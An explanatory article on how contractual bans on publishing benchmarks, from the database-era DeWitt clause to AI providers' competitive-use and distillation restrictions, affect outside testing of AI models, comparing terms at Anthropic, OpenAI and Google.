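# Contractual bans on benchmarking and competitive use of AI models, and the DeWitt clause precedent

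## How outsiders test AI models, and why a contract stands in the way

Companies that develop large AI models let outsiders use them under contract, and two restrictions in these contracts matter to anyone who wants to know what a model can do. A DeWitt clause forbids customers from publishing benchmark results for a product without the vendor's consent. Database vendors have used such clauses since the 1980s, and a few AI providers now have similar terms. A competitive-use ban, which most large AI providers have, forbids customers from using a service or its output to build a rival model, product or service. Both clauses apply to independent testers because they usually have to become customers before they can test a model.

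### Getting at the model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fairly simple software that uses them to turn a prompt into an output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. A model released this way is usually called an open-weight model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer prompts sent through a chat page or an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests. Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that 12 released the weights of their flagship models and 18 did not.

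A tester who has a model's weights can rerun a test a year later on exactly the same model, train the model further, or look at the numbers inside it while it runs. An API customer sees only what the provider sends back, and only while the account stays open. Evaluators call this black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they often get nothing more, which makes their tests less rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this access is at the developer's discretion. The paper sets timely API access as the minimum for a serious outside assessment, preferably with settings the tester can adjust, such as how much the model reasons before it answers.

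Outsiders can't avoid this problem by testing open-weight models if they want to know what the strongest models can do today. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts closed models four to eight months ahead of open ones, so testing the best model requires access from its maker.

Both routes come with terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Anthropic required new Claude users to accept its terms before opening an account. Meta and Stability AI required users to accept a "clickwrap" agreement, by clicking a button, before officially downloading their open-weight models. Developers also sign custom contracts with business partners, and Klyman notes that outsiders cannot tell how far these depart from the published policies.

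### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, while a second model often marks open-ended ones against a list of criteria. Because the tasks and the marking stay the same, people can compare different models, including this year's with last year's. But the score also depends on how the tester runs the model.

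Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators who skip it "risk significantly misestimating what a model can do", according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques. Testers can write prompts that lead the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a Python interpreter or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also use a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated rounds of revision. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase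 in training compute would have.

Further training also counts as elicitation. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested. An API customer can do that only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service.

A hypothetical example shows how much the test setup can change a score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics problems. The tester first gives the model each problem once, in a plain prompt, and it solves 40. Next the tester lets the model write and run code. It now solves 45 problems every time, 20 more on half of its tries, and the remaining 35 never, so a single try at each yields about 55. Finally the tester allows five tries per problem and counts a problem as solved if any try succeeds. The chance of failing all five tries on one of the 20 uncertain problems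 is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent, so the model solves nearly all of them and the score rises to about 64. The model is the same in all three runs, and a press release could truthfully give any of the three scores.

Measured effects can be as large as the invented ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and let them resubmit answers up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, resubmission raised the share of solved questions by 17.3 percentage points over the first answer. The gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, letting models read and write ten times as much text added about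 12 points on average, though the gain varied greatly between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase added almost nothing. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit to a real user, who has to pick one answer without a marking key, because the main analysis gave credit for any correct submission.

The right number depends on the question. A hospital choosing software cares about the single answer a doctor will see, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model with tools and a thousand tries. If only the developer may test the model that thoroughly, or only the developer may publish results, the public learns one of the numbers and cannot find out the others.

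### Who does the testing

Academics publish many tests of AI models, but these are often not very informative. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, comparing the models on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper tested models well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart. Much of that estimate rests on guessed test dates, and the gap was only a third as large among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index. Only about one in five of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost, access and slow publication as possible causes but did not test any of them, so the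 audit is not evidence that contracts are to blame.

Commercial ranking firms are faster. Artificial Analysis runs a standard set of benchmarks on new models and publishes rankings, while Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare pairs of answers. Non-profit groups such as METR and Epoch AI study fewer questions in more depth. METR focuses on what models can do as agents on long tasks.

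Governments have their own evaluators. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI drew on its work with leading US AI organizations for the draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Government testers sometimes get a model directly from its developer, as when Anthropic gave UK AISI a version of its Mythos Preview model to evaluate. A university group that buys access has no such arrangement and works under the standard terms.

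Rival labs also test each other's models. A lab that launches a model usually publishes its scores beside those of competing models, and it has the staff and computing power to test a model much more intensively than a university can. Rival labs are also the customers that competitive-use bans are meant to restrain.

### Distillation

Providers most want to stop distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. LawAI explains that in the original technique, a small "student" model learned from a large "teacher", often from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible output and not just from its final answer. The word now covers looser methods. A developer can send a strong model many prompts and use the prompts and answers as training data, or have the strong model grade a weaker one's attempts. Neither method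 requires the strong model's weights. An early example is Alpaca, a compact model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 from Meta's open Llama weights and answers collected from an OpenAI model.

Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over distilling someone else's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms. Seven months later, in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same companies and three more in a joint cybersecurity advisory. Providers have a commercial reason to object, since the copier saves most of the cost of development. They also cite safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against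 distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to the models' abilities.

Heavy testing can look like distillation to a provider. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. An evaluator who runs a hundred hard tasks many times each within two days of opening an account could fit that description, regardless of how they use the outputs.

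### What a contract can do

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley report that most American courts hold a visitor to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them, for instance through a conspicuous link on the front page. But if a customer posts a model's answers online and another company trains on them, that company has not agreed to the provider's terms. The same is true of someone who downloads open weights that another person has uploaded again without the licence. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that a data-collection firm had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram, because the firm had gathered public pages without logging in.

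If a customer agreed to the terms and then broke one, the provider's quickest remedy is to suspend the account, which it can do without going to court. It can also sue for damages (money to compensate for the loss the breach caused) or an injunction (a court order to stop). As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of account suspensions but of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

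For a tester, though, suspension may be enough of a penalty, because it ends the research. It is also hard to predict. Stanford researchers catalogued the policies of ten leading developers in 2023 and found that three disclosed how they enforced their acceptable use rules and two gave users a justification when they enforced them.

### Saying and making

A DeWitt clause limits what a user may say about a product, and a competitive-use ban limits what a user may make with it. Suppose a university runs a benchmark on a chatbot and posts the scores. This would break a DeWitt clause, even if the scores are excellent, but not a competitive-use ban, because the university has built nothing that competes with the chatbot. A start-up that trains its own chatbot on the product's answers, but publishes nothing about them, would break the competitive-use ban and not the DeWitt clause.

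A lab might test a competitor's model privately to decide what to improve in its own. It publishes nothing and trains on none of the outputs, but it has used the service in developing a rival product. Whether that is a breach depends on the wording of the ban, which varies among providers.

The value of the database precedent depends first on what the AI providers' terms forbid, whether testers hold back or lose accounts because of them, and how rival labs manage to test one another. It also depends on how the law treats those terms. Even a valid contract term may conflict with copyright or antitrust law, and one that no court would enforce can still worry a university's lawyers enough to stop a study.

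## The DeWitt clause in database software

The DeWitt clause is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 DeWitt and two colleagues reported speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's product did badly. Oracle and many of its competitors later barred customers from publishing such tests without permission. More recently, some large vendors have adopted milder conditions.

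### The Wisconsin benchmark

A database system stores data in tables and answers queries about them, such as a request for every customer in Ohio. In 1981 DeWitt's group was finishing DIRECT, an experimental system that divided each query among several processors, and wanted to know how fast it was. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a chapter in Gray's *The Benchmark Handbook* (1991), that no standard database benchmark existed at the time.

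In *Benchmarking Database Systems* (1983), Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill describe tables of data they invented, which let them control how many rows each query would return. The largest table had 10,000 rows. Some queries selected a fraction of the rows. Others joined two tables by matching their rows, computed totals, or added and deleted single rows. The group ran the queries one at a time on a machine with no other users and recorded the elapsed time, usually averaged over several similar queries.

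Besides DIRECT, they tested Oracle version 3.1, university and commercial versions of INGRES, and the IDM 500, a computer built only to run databases. Their results also include IBM's SQL/DS. In the table below, an index is a lookup structure that saves the system from reading every row.

| Task | Oracle | Commercial INGRES | IDM 500 with accelerator | SQL/DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 100 of 10,000 rows, no index | 194.2 s | 38.4 s | 21.6 s | 15.1 s |
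| Find 1,000 of 10,000 rows, with index | 130.0 s | 18.9 s | 8.7 s | 27.5 s |
| Join two tables, no index | over 300 min | 1.8 min | over 300 min | 2.2 min |
| Join two tables, with index | 7.9 min | 0.9 min | 0.4 min | 0.9 min |
| Add one row, no index | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |

On simple searches, Oracle was typically about five times slower than INGRES and the IDM 500, and Bitton and colleagues wrote that the system obviously had "serious performance problems". But Oracle added a row slightly faster than commercial INGRES, and the IDM 500 also needed more than five hours for a join without an index.

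Oracle had some grounds for complaint. The researchers meant to give each system about a megabyte of memory for holding data, but Oracle's software would not run reliably with that much, so they gave it about 50 kilobytes. They argued that this hardly mattered, because cutting commercial INGRES to a similar amount had made virtually no difference, and because a simple search reads each block of data only once, so extra memory would not help. Staff of the companies behind the IDM 500 and commercial INGRES also helped with the tests of their own products. For help with Oracle, the report thanks two people at the electronics company Tektronix and nobody at Oracle.

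### Oracle's reaction

The Oracle figures almost certainly date from after 1982, the year that retellings often give for these events. The group tested Oracle version 3, which Ken Jacobs, an early Oracle employee, dates to 1983 in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007). The figures appear in a technical report whose opening note is dated December 14, 1983. The conference paper that Bitton and colleagues published that year covers only INGRES and the IDM 500. Slides for a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, date the DeWitt clause itself to 1982, before Oracle had released version 3.

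DeWitt has given two accounts of what followed. In the *Handbook* chapter, drafted around 1990, he wrote that the chief executive of one company repeatedly contacted the chairman of his department to complain that the tests had treated its product unfairly. He named no one and mentioned neither a demand for his dismissal nor a licence clause. He was more specific in an interview for eWeek, which Dyck reported in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002). He said that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, had called the chairman and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him.

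The claim that a chief executive complained is fairly well supported, since DeWitt published it within about eight years. The claim that the university was told to fire him rests on DeWitt's memory, almost two decades later, of a call that someone else took. Dyck quotes neither Ellison nor the chairman. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, a later blog post, repeats, as hearsay, a story that Ellison also banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates.

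The origin of the clause is also poorly documented. DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause", except IBM, which still had no such clause in 2002. In a 2021 post, *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin of the database company Databricks say Oracle wrote the first one in response to the benchmark, but their source is Wikipedia. Neither Dyck's article nor the post cites an Oracle licence from the 1980s. The explanation is plausible, but the year Oracle first used the clause and its original wording remain uncertain.

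### What the clause forbids

Recent wordings are easier to find. Cube, a data analysis software company, collected the terms of several dozen database products in a list last updated in June 2022. Under Oracle's licence, customers could not "disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior written consent". Microsoft's SQL Server licence required approval to "disclose to a third party the results of any benchmark test".

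Both clauses restrict disclosure of test results, not testing itself. A bank could compare Oracle with SQL Server and choose the faster one without breaking either licence. But disclosure covers more than publication, and under Microsoft's wording the bank would need approval even to email its figures to another bank.

Some vendors go further and forbid benchmarking itself. Elastic Cloud and Cloudera barred customers from using their services for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", so even a private comparison could be a breach. Oracle's 2020 cloud terms required customers to get approval before running a benchmark, according to *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021), a post on database engineer Mark Callaghan's blog, Small Datum.

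Testers must get written consent before publishing, so they cannot treat a vendor's silence as agreement. Neither Oracle's clause nor Microsoft's sets a deadline for replying or a standard for deciding, so the vendor may refuse consent even for a careful test because the result is bad. InfluxDB Cloud's clause forbade customers to publish benchmark results and did not mention consent.

The clause binds the customer. Some vendors also try to restrict other people through the customer. Dremio Cloud's terms, for example, made customers promise not to let any user or third party publish tests, but even then Dremio has a claim only against its customer.

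The quoted sentences also set no end date. Results for a version the vendor stopped selling ten years ago would still need consent, as long as the licence or the relevant part of it remained in force. American law has put some limits on such terms, notably through the Consumer Review Fairness Act and New York's case against the software company Network Associates.

### A benchmark with a missing product

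The best-documented dispute over consent also involved DeWitt, ten years after the first. Carey, DeWitt and Naughton (1993) were about to publish OO7, a benchmark for object-oriented databases, which store data in the form that certain programming languages use. They posted a note explaining why a well-known product, ObjectStore from Object Design, was missing.

Object Design had cooperated at first. Its results were excellent on a small database but worse on a medium one, and its lawyers then ordered the researchers not to release the figures. A Wisconsin programmer traced the weaker results to a simple communications fault. Fixing it dramatically improved the results on the medium database, and the lawyers sent a second letter permitting publication.

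The researchers then varied how densely the items in the test database were linked, without telling any of the vendors, and ObjectStore turned out to be very sensitive to the change. Object Design thought this was unfair. One day before the deadline for the conference paper, it sent a new version that was supposed to solve the problem. The researchers felt they couldn't use it in the paper because the other vendors had no time to respond to the new tests. They offered to print the old figures in the paper and the new ones in a longer report. Object Design refused and sent a third letter forbidding them to release anything.

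Carey and colleagues complied. They wrote that Object Design wanted the final say over any figures about its product, that no other vendor had asked for this, and that science should not work that way. Their note describes lawyers' letters but quotes no licence, so it is better evidence of how a vendor uses a veto than of any particular clause. Tech Monitor reported that the French company Intellitic withdrew its Matisse database from the benchmark. Intellitic objected to the university's fee and the scale of the test, and argued that Object Design's demand had compromised the benchmark's neutrality.

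Object Design forbade publication when its figures were poor and allowed it when they were good. If vendors generally do this, published results will be too favourable even when every tester is honest. Suppose five groups test a product that is as fast as its rival. Because their set-ups differ, they find it 30 percent slower, 10 percent slower, equal, 10 percent faster and 30 percent faster. The average difference is zero, but if the vendor approves only the two favourable reports, readers see an average advantage of 20 percent.

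### Effects on published tests

Researchers who want to publish without consent can hide the product's name. Olsson and Xin say the clause is a main reason research papers refer to systems by names like "DBMS-X", and why many benchmarks are never published. A paper that hides the name can still show that a new technique beats some commercial product, but a buyer can't use it to choose between products, and the vendor has no reason to respond.

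DeWitt thought the Wisconsin benchmark became popular mainly because it gave impartial measurements of real, named products. Each vendor answered with new figures claiming superiority, customers began asking for results, and vendors had to fix the weaknesses the tests had exposed. The large differences between products in 1983 gradually disappeared. His group later helped produce two benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users, but each covered only one system, to avoid another fight. Neither attracted much interest. DeWitt concluded that "being gun shy was a mistake", though he noted that neither benchmark produced the single overall number that marketing departments like.

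Vendors continued to publish their own benchmark results. SiliconANGLE (2021) quoted a draft Databricks post: "most vendors seem to beat all other vendors according to their own benchmarks". A customer bound by a DeWitt clause may find that a vendor's results are wrong but be unable to publish test results that show it.

The industry responded to vendors' rival claims with a shared test. In 1985 a group led by the computer scientist Jim Gray published the debit/credit benchmark, which simulates simple bank transactions. DeWitt and Levine write in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that the benchmark set off another round of competing claims among vendors, brought dramatic improvements in speed, and led to the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium that sets standard benchmarks. TPC results are more trustworthy because they are audited and come with a report on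 how the vendor ran the test, but vendors don't have to submit any. In November 2021 SiliconANGLE found no published results on TPC-DS, a demanding benchmark for data analysis, for most of the popular cloud products, including those of Amazon, Google and Snowflake. Because DeWitt and Levine trace the TPC to vendors' competing claims, its existence is weak evidence that the DeWitt clause had any effect.

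Nobody in this literature measures how much the clause suppresses benchmarking. Olsson and Xin give no count of disguised or abandoned studies, and Cube gives no figures for its statement that people avoid testing products whose results they cannot publish. The evidence is practitioners' testimony, and Databricks had a commercial interest in the argument. The clause did not stop benchmarking altogether. Taipalus (2023), in *Database management system performance comparisons*, credits benchmark competitions among vendors with much of the progress of the 1980s and 1990s, when the clause was already spreading. The clause more likely affects who publishes, because vendors do not need permission to publish favorable results about their own products.

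### The argument over consent

Vendors have a serious reason to want some control over published benchmarks. Databases are hard to test well because the result depends on memory settings, indexes, hardware and the choice of queries, and a tester who knows one product better than another will probably tune that one better. A competitor may deliberately tune the vendor's product badly, and buyers see only the headline number.

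Taipalus's systematic review of published comparisons independently supports this argument. It found that researchers usually test databases in ways that do not reflect real use and typically leave out details that others would need to repeat the test. If the Wisconsin group had published its first OO7 results for ObjectStore on the medium-sized database, readers would have blamed the product for a communications fault that took a full-time programmer to find. Snowflake's *Why Real Workload Performance is the Metric that Matters* (2026) still argues that wrongly configured systems produce misleading results.

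On Small Datum, Callaghan accepts that benchmarking is hard and that people will get it wrong. He still calls this a bad-faith argument for DeWitt clauses, because vendors have not always pursued truth in their own tests. He expects plenty of misleading marketing without the clauses but thinks the benefits of dropping them outweigh it.

The stronger reply is that requiring the vendor's consent is a poor remedy for bad tests, because neither Oracle's nor Microsoft's clause requires the vendor to judge a test's accuracy. Requiring testers to publish their full configuration would directly address the fault Taipalus found, because anyone, including the vendor, could then repeat the test and show where it went wrong. Repeating a test has also become much cheaper. In 1983 it took a minicomputer with the right disks. When Snowflake answered a competitor's benchmark in 2021, it told readers they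 could reproduce its figures by signing up, spending about $300 and clicking a few buttons.

Publishing the configuration doesn't fully protect the vendor, because a false headline can circulate for weeks before anyone repeats the test, and few buyers will read the correction. That is a reason to give the vendor notice and a chance to reply, but it doesn't justify a permanent veto over publication.

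### Reciprocity clauses

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, instead uses a reciprocity clause. Customers may run benchmarks and publish the results without asking permission. In return, they must disclose everything needed to repeat the test and agree that AWS may benchmark their own products and publish the results, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their terms. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (January 2020) quoted the clause during a quarrel between AWS and Microsoft over benchmarks. It compared the clause to copyleft, the condition in some open-source licences that anyone who distributes a modified version must offer it on the same terms.

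The bargain has almost no effect on a university, since it has no database product for AWS to benchmark. A rival vendor that publishes benchmarks of AWS gives up its own DeWitt clause, at least against AWS, which can then publish benchmarks of the vendor's product.

Microsoft's version, in an undated agreement that Callaghan quoted in 2021, went further. A company that used Microsoft's online services to offer a competing service had to waive any restrictions on benchmarking and competitive use in its own terms, whether or not it ever published a test. Microsoft still kept the ordinary DeWitt clause for SQL Server, which required customers to get its consent before publishing benchmark results.

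Google Cloud combined the two approaches. According to Small Datum, it added a DeWitt clause in October 2020. By June 2022 a customer needed Google's written consent to publish results. As with AWS, the customer also had to supply the details needed to repeat the test and let Google benchmark the customer's public products. Anyone acting for another very large cloud provider needed consent even to run a test.

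### Databricks and Snowflake

In November 2021, a dispute between two data analysis companies, Databricks and Snowflake, led both to change their terms. Databricks announced a record on the TPC-DS benchmark with 100 terabytes of data and filed a full disclosure report on the run, which used 256 machines rented from AWS (Databricks, 2021). It also said its system was 2.7 times faster than Snowflake's and up to 12 times better on price for the same work. Snowflake had no official TPC-DS result, so the comparison relied on a run that Snowflake had not submitted.

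The price claim depends heavily on the set-up. Blocks and Files' *Snowflake rebuts DataBricks' Snowflake performance comparison as lacking integrity* explains that the factor of 12 assumed spare machines, which cloud providers rent out cheaply but which are less reliable. On ordinary machines, Databricks was 7.4 times cheaper.

Snowflake's founders replied on November 12 in *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity* (2021). They called the announcement a marketing stunt, said they had deliberately stayed out of "benchmarking wars", and then published their own results for the same benchmark, in which the two products had about the same price-performance. Databricks stood by its figures.

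By then Databricks had replaced its DeWitt clause with what Olsson and Xin named the "DeWitt Embrace Clause", a reciprocity clause almost identical to the one AWS uses. It lets customers publish tests of anything except beta services, provided they disclose enough for others to repeat the tests and let Databricks test their products in return.

Snowflake's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated November 10, 2021, let customers publish any test of a finished feature if they included all the information needed to repeat it. Unlike Databricks' terms, it required nothing in return. Sources disagree on whether this was a change in policy. Olsson and Xin list Snowflake among the vendors that had used a DeWitt clause, while Callaghan found none in its terms of service as of November 1.

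Snowflake has since tightened its terms slightly. Its April 2023 policy still had the 2021 wording (Snowflake, 2023), but by May 2024 the company had added a condition that customers share their results with it "reasonably in advance" of publication (Snowflake, 2024). Snowflake's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), still on its website in September 2026, keeps that condition. Snowflake can prepare a rebuttal or point out an error, but it cannot stop the customer from publishing unless the test involves a preview feature.

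The two companies still publish competing benchmark figures. In June 2026, Snowflake responded to figures that Databricks had presented for a new product, Reyden. Snowflake reported 12.5 seconds for its own product and 13.2 seconds for Reyden at 100 gigabytes, and 28.2 seconds and 71 seconds, respectively, at one terabyte.

### Which vendors kept the strict form

Not all vendors made the change. Excluding open-source software, whose licences cannot contain such a ban, Cube's 2022 list had 14 services with no DeWitt clause, four with a reciprocity clause and ten with a strict clause. The strict group included Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, Google Cloud and MariaDB's cloud service, along with the vendors that banned benchmarking altogether. Cube invited corrections and has not updated the list since June 2022, so the list shows that these vendors kept strict clauses after the Databricks dispute,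 but not that all of them still have them in 2026.

Other terms may also limit a permission to publish benchmarks. Snowflake's current policy allows benchmarks of its AI features, subject to the policy's other restrictions. One of these forbids customers to use the AI features or their output to help develop, train or test competing products, "including other artificial intelligence models". A company that benchmarks the features to assess its own competing model may therefore be in breach before it publishes anything.

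## What AI providers' terms say about building competing models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, forbid customers to use their services to build competing models, much as Snowflake does with its AI features. Anthropic also forbids using its services to build other kinds of competing products, while OpenAI exempts some models that only sort data. All three bans depend on the word "compete", whose meaning is clear enough for a company that copies a chatbot but much less clear for most other people who train models.

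### The wording at three providers

Anthropic's ban is the broadest. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid individual users of Claude to build products or services that compete with Anthropic's, and count among these the training of "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This could mean that users may not train models that compete with Claude, or that Anthropic counts every model as a competitor. On the second reading, a hobbyist who uses Claude to help train a birdsong detector is in breach. The first reading is more natural, since the clause lists training as an example of competing, but the wording allows both.

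Anthropic's contract for businesses and API customers, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, is clearer. It forbids access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. Customers also may not support anyone else's attempt to do so. The 2024 version had almost the same clause, and Anthropic's terms for schools repeat the current one.

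OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, forbid them to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", where "Output" means the model's answers. OpenAI's European consumer terms and its terms for teachers contain the same sentence. Its business agreement forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided they do not distribute them or sell access to them. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services.

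Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit developers who use its Gemini models from building models that would compete with the services the terms cover. The clause gives two examples, the Gemini API and AI Studio, which is Google's website for trying out the models and building software with them.

| Terms | Effective date | Restricted activity | What customers may not build | Exemptions |
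|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | October 8, 2025 | Any use of the service | Any competing product or service | None in the clause |
| Anthropic, business and API | June 17, 2025 | Any access to the service | Any competing product or service | Anything Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI, consumer | January 1, 2026 | Use of outputs | Competing models | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, business and API | January 1, 2026 | Use of outputs | Competing AI models | Undistributed classifiers and similar models; fine-tuning through OpenAI |
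| Google, Gemini API | March 23, 2026 | Any use of the service | Competing models | None in the clause |

The table's dates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms come from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It lists January 1, 2026 as the effective date of OpenAI's current agreement (ConductAtlas, 2026) and June 17, 2025 for Anthropic's. In October 2026, OpenAI's business terms and Google's Gemini API terms still carried the dates in the table.

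OpenAI's exemption for classifiers was already in the business terms that OpenAI (2023) issued in August of that year. It is almost certainly still in the latest revision, because the version that the US government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026 has the same ban and the same exemption. In the government version, OpenAI conceded one protection that ordinary business customers don't have. It must go through the federal procedure for contract disputes to suspend an agency's service for a breach of the agreement, though it may still suspend service in a security emergency.

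Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade customers to use the services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", whether or not the result competed with anything. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023) forbade only using output to develop models that compete with the Google Cloud Platform. The current Gemini API terms don't ban all model development either, but they cover different services from the two 2023 documents, so the three are not successive versions of one clause.

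### What the differences change

A restriction on using outputs covers much of what a restriction on any use of the service would cover, because nearly everything a customer gets from a language model is output. If a lab asks an OpenAI model to write the program that cleans its training data, that program is output, so the lab has used output to develop a competing model even if it never trains on the model's answers. OpenAI's wording does not restrict some other activities. For example, a lab might time how quickly a rival's service responds and use the measurements to design its own servers. Response times are probably not output, but the lab has used the service, so Google's and Anthropic's wording could cover the measurements.

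Whether a ban covers products or only models matters more. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on top of Claude trains no model, but its assistant may compete with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid competing products but also let customers use Claude "to power products and services" for their own users. Read literally, the ban therefore covers some of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic can approve them or not enforce the ban against them, but either way the start-up depends on Anthropic's goodwill. OpenAI's and Google's bans would not apply to the start-up unless it trained its own model.

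Consumer terms also restrict how users can collect output for a data set. OpenAI's forbid users to extract it "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's generally forbid automated access except through an API key. A researcher who collects answers by running a script on the chat website could breach these terms even if the resulting model competes with no one.

### The meaning of "compete"

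OpenAI's business agreement defines more than 50 terms, but not "compete". The word could mean offering the same kind of product as the provider, offering a product that the provider's customers would switch to, or intending to take the provider's business. These meanings can give different answers for the same model. A free university chatbot that is far weaker than ChatGPT is the same kind of product, but few paying customers would switch to it, and the university has no plan to win them.

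Asking whether buyers would switch seems the most sensible test, since that is what competition usually means in business. But it has an odd result for small specialised models, which people often train to avoid paying for API calls. A company that replaces a million calls a month with its own classifier has taken business from the provider, so the classifier would count as competing even if the company never sold it. OpenAI's exemption is useful because it covers classifiers the customer keeps to itself.

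What counts as competing also changes as providers enter new markets, even if the clause stays the same. ConductAtlas lists "ChatGPT for Clinicians" among the services under OpenAI's business agreement. A company that trained a medical assistant on OpenAI outputs before OpenAI sold anything specifically to doctors might have had good reason to think its product did not compete with OpenAI's. Once OpenAI has such a product, the company has a weaker argument that the next version of its assistant doesn't compete.

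Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the ban. A customer can therefore lose access before any arbitrator rules, even if the arbitrator would later reject Anthropic's interpretation of "compete".

Anthropic has published some guidance. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, an undated help page, lists tools that customers may train on Claude's outputs:

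- sentiment analysis
- content categorization
- summarization
- information extraction
- semantic search
- anomaly detection

It also lists what they may not do, which includes training general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation.

The lists help, but they are inconsistent. Anthropic also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. To train a sentiment classifier on Claude's outputs, a customer would normally have Claude label reviews as positive or negative and then train the classifier to predict those labels, which makes the outputs training targets. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to forbid the usual way of building a tool it has just permitted. It probably has in mind models that imitate Claude's full answers, but the page doesn't limit the phrase that way. The page also requires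 written permission to use the services to train or develop AI models, then permits several kinds of model without requiring it.

The help page is also not clearly part of the contract. The commercial terms incorporate the usage policy, the data processing addendum and several other named documents, but do not name it. A customer accused of a breach could reasonably argue that the page amounts to the "express approval" the terms provide for, but a cautious lawyer would still want Anthropic to confirm this by email.

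### Four hard cases

**A shop's search ranker.** An online shop asks a model to rate how well 50,000 pairs of searches and products match, then trains a small model on the ratings to rank its own search results. This is the easiest case. Anthropic's help page permits semantic search tools, and OpenAI's exemption covers models that organize data, as long as the shop keeps the ranker to itself. If it sells the ranker to other shops, it loses the exemption, but it breaks OpenAI's ban only if the ranker also competes with an OpenAI product. Google's clause concerns competition with "the Services", and its examples are the Gemini API and AI Studio. A shop's ranker would be hard to describe as a rival to either, even though Google has the world's largest search business.

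Suppose a university collects answers from a leading model, trains a small chatbot on them and publishes the weights, as Stanford did with Alpaca. Anthropic's help page rules this out because it forbids general-purpose chatbots, with no exception for small, free or academic ones. OpenAI's exemption doesn't apply either, because the chatbot writes text and the university distributes the model. The university could still argue that a weak research model does not really compete. That is a fair argument on the day of release, but anyone can download the weights, improve them and offer the result commercially. It would be safer to get permission or use a model whose licence allows this kind of training.

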